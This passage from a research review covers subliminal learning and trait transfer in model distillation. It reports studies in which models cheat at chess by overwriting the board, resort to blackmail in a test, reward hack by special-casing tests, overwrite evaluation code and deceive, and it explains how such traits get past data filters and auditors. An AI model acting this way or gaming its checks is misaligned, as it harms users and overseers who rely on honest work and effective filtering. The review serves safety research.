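A simple example is a model with two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training on owls moves the teacher's a to 1, so its number output becomes 1. Training a student to produce the same number output moves both of its parameters equally, to 0.5 each, which gives it half the teacher's preference for owls. In another base model, the preference for owls might depend on a third parameter, which training on numbers would not change.

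The theorem assumes a single training step on the teacher's full output probabilities, with no filtering, whereas the language-model experiments used many steps on sampled, filtered text. One reader objected that the theorem rules out movement away from the teacher but doesn't explain why the student moves so far towards it. Cloud and colleagues replied that an overlap of exactly zero would occur only in a contrived case, but agreed that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results. They also found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where the student learned to recognise digits without training on any digit images or on the teacher's digit predictions.

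Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on numbers the teacher generated teaches the student a similar shift. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues extracted a direction for each of 16 animals and added it to the original model's activations. Students generally learned from numbers to favour the same animals that this steering made the model favour, with a correlation of 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither steering nor subliminal learning ever worked. A different base model represents the same animal by a different direction, so it learns little from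 the numbers.

### How training settings change the effect

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can use. With 10,000 number lists, Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights.

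They also found that the trait usually appeared only under the system prompt the student had seen in training. One student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested the student with the default prompt would have missed the preference.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the finding about rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, which suited some ranks better than others. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. Feng and colleagues chose the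 learning rates that produced the most transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

The effect returned with more data. With 500,000 different lists, even students that trained all their weights acquired the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was a poor substitute at the higher ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a few lists, but with many it has to find a simple change that fits them all, such as adopting the teacher's bias. Lists that are harmless in a small training run can therefore change behaviour in a larger one, and inspecting the lists would not reveal the difference.

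In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that matter more than a favourite animal. They steered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher until it tried to cheat in nearly every game against a chess engine, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait. However, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to 32 possible next tokens at each position, so they received more information than the lists contain.

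Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a skill could pass to a student through the teacher's text alone. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. Training on the remaining answers raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and a variant that adapted only some of the layers reached 59.8%. Training on the original model's answers to the same instructions gave 26.6%. As in the owl experiments, a student from a different model family gained nothing from the teacher's answers.

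Ordinary prose can have the same effect as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested paraphrases that strict filters had checked for faithfulness to the original text. It reports that students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Someone rating the second set of paraphrases by their content would have expected them to weaken the preference.

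*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a test with AI agents in which a stricter filter did not help. The researchers first used keywords to remove destructive actions from 1,200 records of a teacher's work. An AI auditor then found only one more record to remove. Transfer of destructive actions to three students averaged 35.5% before the audit and 41.8% after it. The rise came almost entirely from one student, whose rate went from 8.8% to 27.8%, so it probably reflects chance variation between training runs.

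### Correct answers from teachers with different priorities

Some traits pass between models from different families, though perhaps by a different mechanism than between copies of the same model. Developers therefore can't fully protect themselves by using a teacher from another family.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when this served its objective, and another to avoid the harm. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and used one correct answer from each version. They trained student models built from other base models on these answers, then gave the students simulated management decisions in which avoiding harm had a downside.

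| Student | Teacher | Harm avoided (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | harm-avoiding | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| | harm-accepting | 31.0 | 57.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | harm-avoiding | 51.5 | 64.2 |
| | harm-accepting | 28.1 | 64.1 |

The two datasets could not be told apart by correctness, and the students were about equally skilled, but the students made very different decisions. Tang and Yen had deliberately given the teachers opposite priorities, so the students of two ordinary teachers might well differ less. The effect was also weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and there was no consistent effect on how often students complied with harmful requests.

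Part of the signal was in a small number of word choices. Tang and Yen found the positions where the two teachers would have continued the same text with different tokens, about 2% of the total. Leaving these out of the training loss reduced the gap between students by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce it. Having another model reword the answers didn't eliminate the effect.

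Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar problem with Gemini 3 Flash. After SFT, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test and doubted that the year was 2026. The researchers retrained its base model on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts. Both habits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from OLMo's dataset.

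They then picked out 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's prevented the blackmail, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Apparently, milder signs of the same tendency in Gemini's other answers were enough to teach it to the student when no examples showed the opposite behaviour. The researchers doubt that this is subliminal learning, because the teacher and student did not start from the same base model.

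Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the test with public models. The teacher, Gemma-4-31b-it, almost always chose blackmail in the test scenario. It answered 20,000 of OLMo's prompts, and a Nemotron model was trained on the answers.

| Student's training data | Blackmail (%) |
|---|---|
| none (original Nemotron) | 4.7 |
| all of Gemma's answers | 25.8 |
| role-play prompts deleted | 26.2 |
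| role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B instead | 8.7 |

Conmy also tested honesty on subjects that the Chinese government censors. A Llama model trained on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to general prompts denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, compared with about 1% before training. Filtering could hardly help, because a classifier found that only 4 of the 20,000 answers touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. Adding 660 prompts about China lowered the rate to about 5% when they came with honest answers from another teacher, but raised it to 48% when they came with Qwen's answers.

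In both studies, supplying good answers worked much better than removing suspicious ones. A filter can't supply good answers, however accurate its ratings are, because it only decides what to keep.

### Honest solutions that led to more cheating

A prompt can also leave traces in an answer. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz et al., 2025) refers to an August 2025 experiment in which training on perfectly labelled data still produced a reward hacker. GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating a particular input as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and 28% of its solutions cheated this way.

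The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and used an AI judge to select honest ones. They then searched the results by hand and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and an honest program. They deleted the system prompt that had encouraged cheating and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the examples.

After fine-tuning, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest programs.

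They suspect the reasoning made the difference. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered adding a workaround to pass the test, then wrote the correct function. The program would get a perfect rating, but the student also learns to imitate the thoughts about passing the test. Because the system prompt is deleted, the student learns to have such thoughts without being asked.

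Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In a random sample of ten traces, the researchers judged two to be as suspicious as the example above, one borderline and seven innocent.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Training without the system prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. These two already reasoned about tests a great deal, so the honest endings may have affected them more than the suspicious reasoning did. Every model cheated more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, so the effect can't depend entirely on a shared base model. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

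Several readers questioned the result. One pointed out that developers already generate answers using a special prompt, then train a model on those answers without the prompt, so that it behaves as if the prompt were still there. The researchers agreed that their method is a version of this, but they were surprised that the effect remained after they had removed every answer that showed the behaviour requested in the prompt.

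Another objection was that filtering might have removed the problems that are easy to cheat on, leaving those where the model could only talk about cheating. The researchers replied that when they sampled ten solutions per problem, they usually got an honest one even where cheating was common. They also accepted a proposal to keep only reasoning that doesn't mention tests, and predicted that this would shrink the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models.

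A third reader criticised the claim that training on the honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheating solutions. The examples in the ordinary training still included the prompt that encouraged cheating, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to. The criticism of that comparison is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding that the model cheated more after training on the honest examples than it did originally.

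The most important missing test is training on the programs without the reasoning, which the researchers agreed would be very informative. Until someone runs it, the evidence for their explanation is indirect. That evidence also comes from one kind of coding task and a very small dataset. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models reward hack today.

### Training the same answers under a different prompt

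If removing a bad prompt can make honest answers harmful, adding one might make flawed answers safer. Inoculation prompting, the remedy for emergent misalignment described earlier, does this with a fixed dataset by including a request for the bad behaviour in the training prompts and omitting it in later use.

However, a later prompt can undo the protection. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code under a prompt that called them malicious and evil. They rarely showed wider misalignment by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out. Even telling a model that it writes secure code brought out some misalignment.

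In recontextualization, a method from Azarbal and colleagues, the model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages a misbehaviour. It then trains on those answers as if they were replies to a prompt that permits or requests the misbehaviour. The method doesn't change how answers are scored.

One of their experiments used best-of-n selection with a deliberately bad rating. Users asked for a piece of work and mentioned a flawed measure of success, such as the presence of certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer that scored highest on the flawed measure. This normally taught the model to exploit such measures. When the training prompts invited it to overfit to the evaluation criteria, the model exploited flawed measures less than it had before training.

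The two prompts had to differ, because using the same prompt for writing and training increased exploitation, whatever the prompt said. A general invitation to overfit worked better than a description of the exact trick, so developers may not have to foresee every way a rating can go wrong.

In another experiment, the reward ranked lies that a lie detector missed highest, then honest answers, then lies that it caught. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training. When it caught 95%, ordinary training did slightly better, lowering deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization lowered it to 6.0%. The method is therefore most useful when the rating is poor, though it did little harm when the rating was good. In the 2026 conference version, Azarbal and colleagues also report that the method reduced sycophancy and stopped models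 from learning to overwrite the code that evaluates them.

The method sometimes made models slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because it trained them on honest answers to prompts that told them to lie. Azarbal and colleagues also warn that the benefit may fade over longer training runs, which they have not tested.

In all these experiments, an answer's score was the same whichever prompt accompanied it in training, yet the prompt affected whether the student behaved better or worse. A rating of the finished answer also leaves out which model wrote it, what instructions that model was following and its reasoning. Developers can record all of this when they generate the data, but can't reliably recover it from the answer later.
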